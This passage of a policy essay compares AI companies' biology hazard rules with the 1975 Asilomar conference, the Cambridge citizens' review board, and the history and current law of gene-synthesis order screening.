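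Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* proposed a more exact test, based on biologists' agreement since 2024 not to create mirror life. These organisms would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, and immune systems might fail to fight them off. The column gives five conditions that made this restraint hold: the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on developing the capability first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Recombinant DNA in 1974 met most of these conditions, at least roughly. The Asilomar organisers noted in 1975 that the technique still had no practical application, although the first patent application and the first biotechnology firm date from the same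 few years. AI in 2026 fails the conditions on commercial money and state rivalry, and its pioneers are offering to slow down rather than stop. Mint's conditions may be stricter than necessary, since they come from a single case. But AI misses at least two of them by a wide margin, so Asilomar gives little reason to expect the industry's self-restraint to hold.

Governments also reacted differently. NIH appointed its advisory committee within three months of the 1974 letter. President Trump first responded to the AI executives by calling the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and rejecting the need for guardrails, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. House Democrats, however, demanded time to pass regulations. If Fredrickson was right that scientists were abandoning their promises after little more than a year, companies with far more to lose may need a public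 body to step in even sooner.

All these comparisons concern pauses in development rather than refusals to help users, and the two can have opposite effects. A slower pace would delay Anthropic's next model without changing the rule for the researcher in Lyon, while the broad biology block in June brought Fable's release forward. Someone who approves of Amodei's essay because it reminds her of 1974 does not yet have a reason to approve of the block.

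The containment scheme of 1975 is a better precedent for defenders of hazard rules. Like the Asilomar organisers, Anthropic sorts work by estimated danger and prohibits the most dangerous. It also began with its strictest rule and eased it in August when its classifier improved, much as Berg and colleagues had recommended for laboratories. Vetted access somewhat resembles a high-containment laboratory, where approved people may do work that others may not. But a biologist in 1975 could read in a journal which precautions her experiment needed and then take them herself, by installing the cabinet and ordering the weakened strain. Fable will pass the Lyon researcher's question to a weaker model until Anthropic approves her application, whatever equipment she buys.

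## The view that the biologists of 1975 had no mandate either

The comparison with Asilomar helps AI companies only if the biologists had a right to make the rules in 1975. Several historians and social scientists argue that they did not. They say the public should have decided whether and for what purposes people re-engineer living things, but Berg and his colleagues turned this into a question about laboratory safety that only biologists could answer. On this view, an AI company that cites Asilomar as its model would be repeating the biologists' mistake.

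J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University made this case in *Taking responsibility* (2025), published in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference. He argues that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its approach, in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return, than in its rules. He thinks this approach may secure acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ended in "reactive distrust". Ten years earlier, he had argued that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong, a phrase that Blue and Hogan (2024) apply to AI in *Getting democracy wrong*. They want the public to work out together what it hopes to get from a technology. They say that under the Asilomar model, people wait for experts to tell them what to worry about.

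The argument doesn't assume that anyone was dishonest. If the problem is that an engineered bacterium might escape, then experts on bacteria are the right people to solve it, and they will do so with safety cabinets and weakened strains. Who will own the technique and whether anyone should alter human embryos are never discussed, because containment doesn't settle either question. Afterwards, the rules look like an answer to the whole controversy. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, says that the biologists "redefined the genetic engineering problem as a technical one", and that technology companies now do the same with moral questions about their products.

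Two histories laid the groundwork for this criticism. Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) is a social history of the recombinant DNA controversy, and Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) compares American and British policy. Both treat the decision to discuss only hazards as political, even if the people who made it thought they were just keeping to the subject.

### Who attended and what they left out

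Much of the critics' evidence is undisputed, because it also appears in an account by Donald Fredrickson, a former NIH director who thought well of the conference. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) records that Berg took suggestions but chose the invitees himself, and that all of them belonged to the elite of molecular biology. Apart from the reporters, the only non-scientists were four lawyers. One of them, Daniel Singer, the husband of the organiser Maxine Singer, picked the legal panel. The list of participants includes scientists from Merck, General Electric, Searle and the Italian drug company Lepetit, but nobody representing laboratory technicians or the towns around the laboratories. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute, who voted against the final statement, later regretted the absence of ecologists.

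On the third morning the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group wrote that decisions about this research "must not be made without public participation" and asked the participants to continue the moratorium until the public had ways to contribute. The signatories were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, among them Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. According to Fredrickson, the conference never formally discussed the letter. The letter is probably the critics' best evidence, because it shows that colleagues whose competence nobody in the room could question were already demanding a public role during the conference.

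Critics also object that the agenda left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. The historian Charles Weiner said the conference concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology, who attended, complained in 1975 that the participants had not explicitly considered the research's possible social or ethical consequences, including the engineering of human beings (Inf'OGM, 2025).

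The organisers narrowed the discussion deliberately and have defended doing so. Alexander Capron, one of the four lawyers, brought many of them back to Asilomar in 2000, together with historians, ethicists and officials. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, he wrote that the group agreed the 1975 meeting had succeeded because the organisers had restricted the discussion to safety. The critics agree that the discussion was restricted but object to the restriction, which Berg thought had made agreement possible.

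The 1975 conference's omission of weapons matters more for AI than the critics usually notice. Containment protects people from accidents, but it does little against somebody who wants to release an organism, since that person can carry it out of the lab. AI companies' hazard rules for biology are mainly about deliberate misuse, and the conference made no rule about it that anybody could imitate.

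### What the participants wanted

Green goes further and questions the biologists' motives. He writes that calls for greater public participation frightened them into organising the conference, and he quotes an earlier account's claim that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar".

The record supports part of this. The scientists did want to keep control, and people said so in front of reporters. On the second day the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that a panel's recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening the lawyer Roger Dworkin explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and suggested in passing that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over their research. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to close ranks and show the world they could finish what they had begun.

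Lederberg's position fits poorly with the critics' argument, however. He feared that voluntary rules would become law, and he voted against the organisers' statement. A biologist whose only aim was to keep legislators away could as reasonably have opposed the guidelines as supported them.

The claim about why the biologists met is weaker still, because the dates don't fit. Berg postponed the riskiest part of his own experiment in the autumn of 1971, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it, and his group was planning the conference three months before its letter made the subject news. The hearings, town meetings and bills came mostly after Asilomar. Some participants also gave something up. Within a month or so of the letter, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he was doing and arguing for tighter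 restrictions. The organisers also asked that the conference put little emphasis on the benefits of the research, an unlikely request if their aim was public relations.

Fredrickson was not neutral, since he had enforced the rules himself, but the dates do not depend on his sympathies. The critics' main argument does not rely on the claim about the biologists' motives, because even a conference of entirely selfless biologists would have had no public mandate.

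### Nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts

Critics of Asilomar can point to the Cambridge City Council as a rival model. In the summer of 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, NIH's second-strictest containment level. The council held two crowded hearings, on 23 June and 7 July. At the second, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up an Experimentation Review Board.

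The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members, and he explained his choice in a letter to the council. Sullivan (1976) had considered a board of supporters and opponents with some neutral citizens in between, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He had also considered a board of scientists. He rejected that because the scientists were themselves divided, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He mentioned, too, the problem of letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them. So he appointed nine residents:

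- Francis Comunale, the city's commissioner of health and hospitals, as chairman
- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as his deputy
- Mary Lucille Banach, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- John Brusch, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, the later author of *Genetic Alchemy*
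- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor

The board could hire scientific consultants with the manager's approval, request laboratory plans and reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and take questions from residents. Sullivan asked it whether P3-level research might harm public health in the city, and told it to review the NIH guidelines when answering.

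Sullivan asked the board about safety, not about whether anyone should engineer living things or who should profit from it. The critics complain both that the wrong people made the decisions at Asilomar and that they decided too narrow a question. Cambridge dealt with only the first complaint.

Cramer reports in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* that the board had two months. It took five. By January 1977 it had eight members and Hayes was its chair. Dalton describes the evening it presented its findings in *DNA, Eventually*, a report for Harvard's student newspaper. The board recommended that the city allow the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use weakened bacteria of at least the EK2 standard, which NIH did not require for all P3 work. The board took the idea from a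 study at the University of Michigan, and Hayes defended it as an extra precaution that would cause researchers little trouble.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who favoured the research, had only one reservation, which was about the extra requirement. He thought it would have been safe enough for P4 experiments and doubted that any of the 12 other sites funded by NIH imposed it. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement". The mayor had asked for the ban to be extended by 90 days, but the council extended it by 30. This didn't delay Harvard, because its laboratory wasn't ready, but MIT had to wait.

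According to the National Library of Medicine, the rules the city then adopted also went beyond NIH's by requiring universities to include representatives of laboratory technicians on their biohazard committees and to give workers safety training. The city also created a standing committee to oversee the research. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that three members of the original board advised the committee in December.

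The residents therefore settled on safeguards close to the scientists', though one step stricter on bacteria and rather more attentive to staff. Observer (2026), an opinion article that proposes the board as a model for AI, calls the safeguards "strikingly similar" to Asilomar's. It also credits Cambridge's clear rules with making the city a centre of biotechnology. That claim is harder to accept, because companies had reason to settle near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules were.

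The board mattered even though its rules were similar, because people care who decides on rules as well as whether the rules are good. In Cambridge, the content of the rules stayed nearly the same while the people deciding on them changed, and this changed how people received them. A leading opponent of the research praised the board just after it ruled against him, and people seldom praise a body they think had no right to decide.

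### What defenders can say

Defenders of the biologists often argue first that the herpes experiments of 1974 would have gone ahead before anyone could set up a citizens' board. That is a good defence of the moratorium but a poor one of the conference, because by February 1975 the dangerous experiments had already stopped and the organisers could have taken longer to decide who should write the next set of rules. The Cambridge board was also faster than NIH's expert committee, taking five months while the committee took about ten to write its guidelines, although the board started from NIH's finished text.

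Berg put more weight on competence. In his retrospective accounts, which Blue and Hogan summarise, he attributed the success of 1975 to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address. But at the conference itself, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemic disease. By Fredrickson's account, they admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little. The organisers had reserved the question for experts, but many of those experts came from fields that did not deal with epidemic disease.

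Sixteen reporters sat through the whole conference, which was unusual for a scientific meeting, and Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that their presence had increased public trust. But they had agreed to file no stories until the conference ended, and NIH's committee adopted the provisional statement the next day. Newspaper readers could therefore learn what the biologists had decided but had little chance to influence it.

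The best reply is that the biologists needed no mandate to make a promise about their own work, and that NIH, which had the authority to set conditions on its grants, turned that promise into a rule for everyone it funded. NIH could also loosen the rule, and later did. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), an essay on the science and society blog Making Science Public, explains this using the philosophy of language. It calls the 1975 statement a "commissive", an utterance such as a promise, by which speakers bind themselves. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) likewise treats the history of the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.

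This reply answers much of the criticism, but it makes the legitimacy of the biologists' decisions in 1975 depend on what NIH did in 1976. If NIH had done nothing, Berg's statement would have remained an agreement among colleagues about a matter that affected their neighbours. The reply also doesn't address the objection that the agenda was too narrow, because NIH adopted the biologists' question as well as their answer.

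### The anniversary meeting of 2025

The organisers who returned in 2000 had already concluded that the old model would no longer work. Views on biotechnology had polarised, and disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not settle commercial and ethical objections. Business interests in genetics had also given scientists conflicts of interest. Hurlbut's "reactive distrust" fits the disputes over food, though it is hard to say how much of that distrust came from Asilomar and how much from the companies that sold the seeds.

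More than 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of its main organisers, told them that the summit was partly an attempt to grapple with criticisms of the 1975 conference. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that he described three competing memories of that conference: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good research, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. The critics have had some success, since an organiser of the anniversary gave their version equal standing.

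The guest list and agenda changed accordingly. Regulators, social scientists, artists and company founders attended, along with a group of 60 younger participants, and the organisers explicitly included indigenous organisations. Biological weapons, which were excluded in 1975, became part of one of the five themes, and the others included AI in biotechnology and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Some participants still noticed gaps in attendance. Kong (2025) writes of "our own collective bubble" in *On Trust*, a text that came out of the meeting, and a participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter was "among the few Africans" present.

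The summit produced 27 "entreaties", defined as humble but urgent requests for engagement, instead of one statement. Each entreaty needed the support of about 30 participants, or 10%, to be published. Making Science Public welcomes the open disagreement but points out that a request, unlike a promise, does not commit the person making it to anything. No agency could use the entreaties as NIH used the 1975 statement. The essay adds that the public was mainly an audience on both occasions.

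The Cambridge board is evidence that a meeting can include a wide range of people and still reach decisions. Its members were as mixed as a small group could be, and they produced rules because a city with legal authority had given them a single question to answer. The summit of 2025 had five themes and no authority behind it, and its organisers asked for entreaties rather than rules.

### If the critics are right about AI

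Blue and Hogan apply the criticism to the Future of Life Institute's AI principles of 2017 and to its open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. They note that prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent from the 2017 conference. They read the letter's promise to give society "a chance to adapt" to AI as suggesting that society must adjust to whatever the laboratories build. They fault the AI conference for dwelling on speculative catastrophes instead of present harms, whereas critics of the 1975 biologists complain that they refused to look beyond the immediate hazard. These complaints conflict unless the real objection is to who sets the agenda, and I think that objection is the one that holds up.

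Green's example from AI policy is a reason not to assume that a public body solves the problem. The European Commission appointed an expert group on AI with 52 members, four of them ethicists. One of the ethicists, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for drafting red lines that AI applications should not cross, but industry representatives had the red lines removed.

The most damaging point for AI companies comes from Berg, who defended Asilomar. He wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. The method he defended was therefore meant for publicly funded scientists, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI work for companies.

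If the critics are right, a hazard rule gains no legitimacy from resembling what the biologists did. Like them, Anthropic could halt work voluntarily, publish its reasons and loosen its rules as knowledge improves, and still lack a mandate. The rule might still be a good one, as the containment rules largely were, but its defenders would have to show that some public with the authority to decide had accepted it.

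The Cambridge board suggests what such a public could decide. Its nine residents could have said how much blocked research is acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe, even though they could not have trained a classifier. They had a claim to decide for Cambridge because they lived next to the laboratories. Nobody has yet proposed a convincing equivalent for a model that people use in Lyon and Jakarta.

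## The view that gene-synthesis screening is the closer precedent

Companies that make DNA to order have never claimed a public mandate, and few people have demanded one from them. When a stranger orders part of a dangerous virus, the supplier checks the order and the customer and may decline to fill it. Proponents of this comparison would say that Anthropic does much the same when Fable declines a virology question, because in both cases a seller turns down business over what the buyer might do with the product. On this view, AI developers should follow the DNA suppliers, who have a common standard for checking both orders and customers.

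Most of the argument comes from people writing about DNA. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the fullest theory in *Self-Governance in Science*. He reviews the history of private regulation and asks which features of a market make private standards stable and enforceable, how governments can encourage them, and when private power might be legitimate. He draws mainly on economics, whereas earlier books stressed sociology and political science.

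Others reached parts of the same position. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that statutes are slow to write and hard to update as the technology changes, so voluntary industry standards backed by government policy would work better for gene synthesis. IRGC's *Public Sector Governance of Emerging Risks* (2012) drew lessons for other emerging risks from DNA synthesis. In *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), Diggans and Leproust, of the supplier Twist Bioscience, wanted "know your customer" checks across the whole synthetic biology industry and its supply chain. A model that helps redesign a virus shell is arguably now part of that supply chain, though Diggans and Leproust did not have chatbots in mind.

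Gene-synthesis screening avoids some of the problems with Asilomar as a precedent. The biologists of 1975 ranked the dangers themselves, whereas the suppliers took their list of dangerous organisms from governments. A supplier that declines an order also claims no authority over the customer, who can try another company, though this means that a terrorist can do the same.

### From a smallpox fragment to a common protocol

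In 2002 biologists at Stony Brook in New York built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening policies that followed. The American supplier Blue Heron had agreed after the 2001 attacks to test software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every supplier screen its orders, and that a clearing house look for related orders placed with different companies.

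A law of December 2004 gave the suppliers their own reason to act. It made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and it defined the smallpox virus to include any virus with at least 85% of its gene sequence. The virus in the smallpox vaccine arguably meets that definition, so a company could fear that filling a harmless order would make it party to a serious crime.

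In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a piece of smallpox DNA, using an invented company name and the address of a house in London. The piece had 78 of the virus's roughly 185,000 base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. He had asked scientists to help him choose a fragment that posed as little hazard as possible. Nobody could have made smallpox from it, but he reported that many suppliers screened only some of their orders or none.

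That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a first consortium. They wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for regulation they considered sensible before a disaster led to worse rules. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The US government could have taken over at this point, as NIH had done in 1976. In December 2006 the NSABB recommended that the government mandate common screening standards and tie federal research funding to the use of suppliers that met them. A working group of federal agencies preferred voluntary guidelines, which officials could update more easily and which needed no new regulator. The government took almost 20 years to accept the board's advice on funding.

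The companies meanwhile produced two competing standards. Five German firms had formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in 2007 and were drafting a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, NIH's public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would decide on the closest match. Experts were expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, two of the largest suppliers, announced a faster and cheaper alternative, in which software alone would check orders against a preselected list of worrying sequences.

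*Nature* called this a "standards war". Maurer told the magazine that a company with a lower standard could drag down the whole industry in "a race to the bottom". In this case the industry moved toward the higher standard. Critics objected that the automated check would be less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its two sponsors had withdrawn it by September.

The IASB finalised its code on 3 November. Its five members pledged to adopt it, and Maurer, who had helped to develop it, expected the contest to end if enough others joined, according to Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. The biggest suppliers did not join. On 19 November GeneArt and DNA2.0 founded the IGSC with Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, and published their own protocol. It was very similar to the IASB's and included review by a human expert, which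 GeneArt and DNA2.0 had tried to do without a few months earlier.

This is good evidence that an industry can settle on the stricter of two standards without a law. It probably did so partly because the cheaper standard was public, so critics could compare it with what companies were already doing. Every supplier also stood to lose if somebody built a weapon with DNA from any one of them. GeneArt's chief executive, Ralf Wagner, wrote in Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record". AI developers have a similar interest in one another's conduct, but so far each has written its own hazard rule.

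### How a supplier handles an order

Suppose the gene-therapy researcher in Lyon designs her virus shell without Fable's help and orders the gene for it from an IGSC member. The IGSC's protocol has five parts: sequence screening, customer screening, record-keeping, refusal and reporting, and compliance with regulations such as export controls. Human review is part of the screening.

Software first compares her sequence with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one public databank, such as GenBank. (In 2009 the consortium was still compiling its database, and members used their own.) The software then translates the DNA into protein and compares that too, because most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, have several spellings in DNA. A protein of 100 amino acids typically has more than 10⁴⁰ possible spellings, so somebody could order one that looks little like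 the natural gene. US guidance recommends six translations of every order, because DNA has two strands and cells read its letters in threes, which allows three starting points on each strand.

Dangerous bacteria share many everyday genes with harmless relatives, so a resemblance to a pathogen does not by itself make an order suspicious. The 2010 US guidance therefore used a "best match" test, under which the supplier should follow up if a 200-base-pair stretch of the order resembles a regulated organism more closely than it resembles any unregulated one.

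Adeno-associated viruses cause no known disease and are not on the control lists, so the supplier would probably not flag the order from Lyon. Fable would have declined to help design the same shell. Suppliers can screen this narrowly because governments have already named the organisms that worry them. AI developers have no comparable official list of questions, and a list of known organisms can easily miss a newly designed one. A developer that copied the suppliers exactly would block far less than Anthropic does and would miss much of the danger that Anthropic gave as its reason for blocking.

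The supplier screens the researcher whatever she orders. It asks for her institution, shipping address, country, telephone number and email, and checks her name against national databases. If her sequence came from a select agent or an export-controlled organism, the supplier would also verify her independently and ask how she planned to use it. Anthropic, by contrast, checks only the people who apply for vetted access.

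Vetted access also raises a problem that gene-synthesis suppliers faced earlier. During the consultation on the US guidance, some people asked for a list of approved customers, so that a respectable laboratory would not have to be vetted again by each company. Officials thought this impractical because companies would have to share their customer lists and update them too often.

If the software finds a match, a human expert reviews it and accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. According to Diggans and Leproust, interpreting such matches generally takes a PhD in bioinformatics. Fable's fallback has no real equivalent to the middle option, because nobody contacts the laboratory to ask about the project. A supplier has some time before it must ship, while people who type a question expect an answer at once. AI developers can therefore copy the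 suppliers' checks on customers more easily than their judgement of individual cases.

The supplier keeps its screening records for eight years. The US guidance recommends the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful reason. Anthropic stores Fable traffic for 30 days, which would be of little use to an investigator who started a year later.

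A company that rejects an order also alerts the other members if the order causes significant concern. The alert is meant to stop "venue shopping", in which a customer tries one supplier after another until one fills the order. In the United States, the company can also call the FBI. DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017) pointed out in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* that many countries have no appropriate authority to call.

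A customer whose order the company refuses has no right of appeal. Some people suggested one during the 2009–2010 consultation, but the US Department of Health and Human Services rejected the idea because companies already reserve the right to turn down orders for many reasons. Gene-synthesis screening therefore also lacks the impartial review that Abiri wants for AI rules. DiEuliis and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how many orders suppliers flagged, so it is hard to say how many customers have had reason to complain.

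### Later versions of the protocol

The consortium published a second version in November 2017. It requires an annual update of the database, and members may supply genes of regulated pathogens only to bona fide laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". Members also agreed not to make any sequence whose best match is the smallpox virus, whatever the customer's credentials. This makes the rule stricter than anything in Anthropic's original plan for vetted access, which would have removed the biology safeguards altogether for a few researchers.

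Version 2.1 (May 2020) recommended screening pools of oligonucleotides, short single strands of DNA that a modestly equipped laboratory can join into whole genes. Version 3.0 (September 2024) brought the protocol closer to new American rules. Under version 3.0, members sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers only if the resellers identify the final users.

For years the protocol did not cover orders as short as the one that had embarrassed the industry, *The Guardian*'s fragment of 78 base pairs. In 2017, according to DiEuliis and colleagues, members were screening double-stranded DNA longer than 200 base pairs. A supplier that checked its customers might still have noticed that the reporter's company did not exist. US guidance did not lower the threshold to 50 until 2023.

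### Acceptance or convenience

Suppliers outside the United States have been joining the IGSC, or copying its methods, for most of its 17 years. Several things gave its protocol credibility with them, though some are much better evidence of acceptance than others.

The lists of organisms contributed most to the acceptance of screening. The database draws on the US select agents, the US Commerce Control List, European Union controls and the list of the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The group has 43 members, according to Battelle's *Who are the Organizations Behind Biosecurity Control Lists?*, and France is one of them. If a supplier refuses to sell the researcher in Lyon part of a listed virus, it applies a judgement that her own government helped to make. France did accept the list, though for the purpose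 of controlling exports. China does not belong to the group, so its government had no such part in the list that a supplier would apply to a customer in Shenzhen.

Foreign membership is the next best evidence. BGI of China and Bioneer of Korea joined the consortium between about 2015 and 2017, when US rules did not yet require anyone to buy from companies that screened. They could have stayed out but, like the forest owners Cashore studied, they signed up to the standard itself.

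Even so, their reasons were probably commercial. DiEuliis and colleagues trace the founding of the IGSC to worries about legal liability. American buyers also account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, so a supplier that wants those customers has good reason to look careful. Cashore's term for support based on self-interest like this is pragmatic legitimacy. The support came from the companies, and BGI's membership did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

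The consortium also put its protocol on its website, as SynBioBeta reported. Any company could then read the rules, adopt them without joining, or argue that they were wrong. Publication made informed acceptance possible, but it doesn't prove that anyone accepted the rules. The disclosure was also incomplete, because each company keeps the details of its own screening system private.

US government guidance is harder to assess. Officials published a draft eight days after the founding of the IGSC, and the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (Federal Register, 2010), came 11 months later. Anyone could comment in between, and some people thought the 200-base-pair threshold too short while others thought it unscientific. The officials agreed that it was arbitrary and recommended screening every order of double-stranded DNA, but the screening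 only had to detect dangerous stretches of 200 base pairs or more. The guidance received much more public debate than any AI developer's hazard rule has. But it was voluntary and American, and by itself it gave a Korean company no additional reason to recognise the rule.

The companies published their screening protocol before the government published its guidance, although the government had been working on the subject since 2007. Suppliers now tend to reverse that order. Diggans and Leproust put the guidance first and the consortium after it. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the IGSC based its protocol on federal guidance. The mistake may be innocent, but it suggests that suppliers think a private rule has more authority when a government backs it.

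Public bodies abroad later took up the idea on their own authority. In March 2024 the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO (2024), a standard on the quality of synthetic genes that includes screening for dangerous sequences of 50 base pairs or more and identifying customers. In October 2024 the British government issued guidance that resembles the American guidance but has some provisions of its own, such as that suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months. Britain had treated the American containment rules similarly in 1976, keeping the principle and rewriting the procedure. But the standard and the British guidance came some 15 years after the protocol, so they cannot explain why companies followed it before then.

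The suppliers' rule spread among companies mostly because it was convenient, but it drew on government lists that had already gained acceptance elsewhere. An AI developer can't claim even that much acceptance for a rule whose categories its own staff drew up.

### What outsiders cannot confirm

The IGSC's best-known statistic is that its members supposedly represent 80% of the industry. In the IGSC's 2009 announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five founders claimed to have about 80% of worldwide gene-synthesis capacity. The press immediately reported the figure as a share of other things. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) called it a share of the synthetic DNA market, and the trade magazine GEN called it a share of all synthesised genes.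 These shares may differ, since a company with large production capacity may have modest sales.

The figure then stayed at about 80% while the industry changed. In 2017, DiEuliis and colleagues wrote that 11 members held 80% of the market. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* and Battelle also put the figure at roughly 80%, one as a share of the industry and the other as a share of capacity. All three could be right if new members joined about as fast as new competitors appeared, but nobody seems to have measured the share independently.

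Even a correct market share would be a poor measure of safety, because someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier that does not screen. The share of companies that screen is a more useful measure, and it is evidently lower. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. The first target, set seventeen years after the founding announcement, is for more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines for making it to screen both orders and customers.

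Membership is also weaker evidence of good screening than it sounds. A company must show that it can screen before joining, but the IGSC does not require retesting, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A workshop report, *Testing Sequence Screening*, describes the two sets of sequences that the consortium uses for the entrance test. One is small, and the other has 1,000 sequences, most of them not controlled. Neither is meant to be comprehensive, and the report calls both "significantly out of date". A supplier could therefore have passed an easy test years ago and let its screening deteriorate since. Independent researchers have bought worrying sequences from both members and non-members.

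Companies outside the consortium may skip screening, which saves them money. Gammack calls the present system "largely an honor system", in which companies have agreed on how to behave and asked one another to comply. Gammack works in the business, so this description should carry some weight with anyone who wants AI developers to adopt the suppliers' arrangement unchanged.

### The law at the end of 2026

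Laws on possessing and exporting dangerous pathogens have applied to some synthetic DNA for years, but by December 2026 none of the four largest jurisdictions in this debate had required all suppliers to screen orders.

| Jurisdiction | Main measure on screening | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers who sell to them, in stages until October 2027 |
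| European Union | Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 | Nobody yet; once adopted, every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers follow the IGSC protocol |

In October 2023 President Biden ordered US agencies to make gene-synthesis screening a condition of research funding, and the resulting framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered a replacement by August. The replacement arrived 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation.

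Under the new policy, researchers with federal life-science grants must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (single letters of DNA or RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers itself. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and its eligibility for new funding for up to five years.

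This would address several of the IGSC's weaknesses, especially its practice of testing members only when they join. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that somebody could still order many fragments below the threshold from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and that many older ones are already in use.

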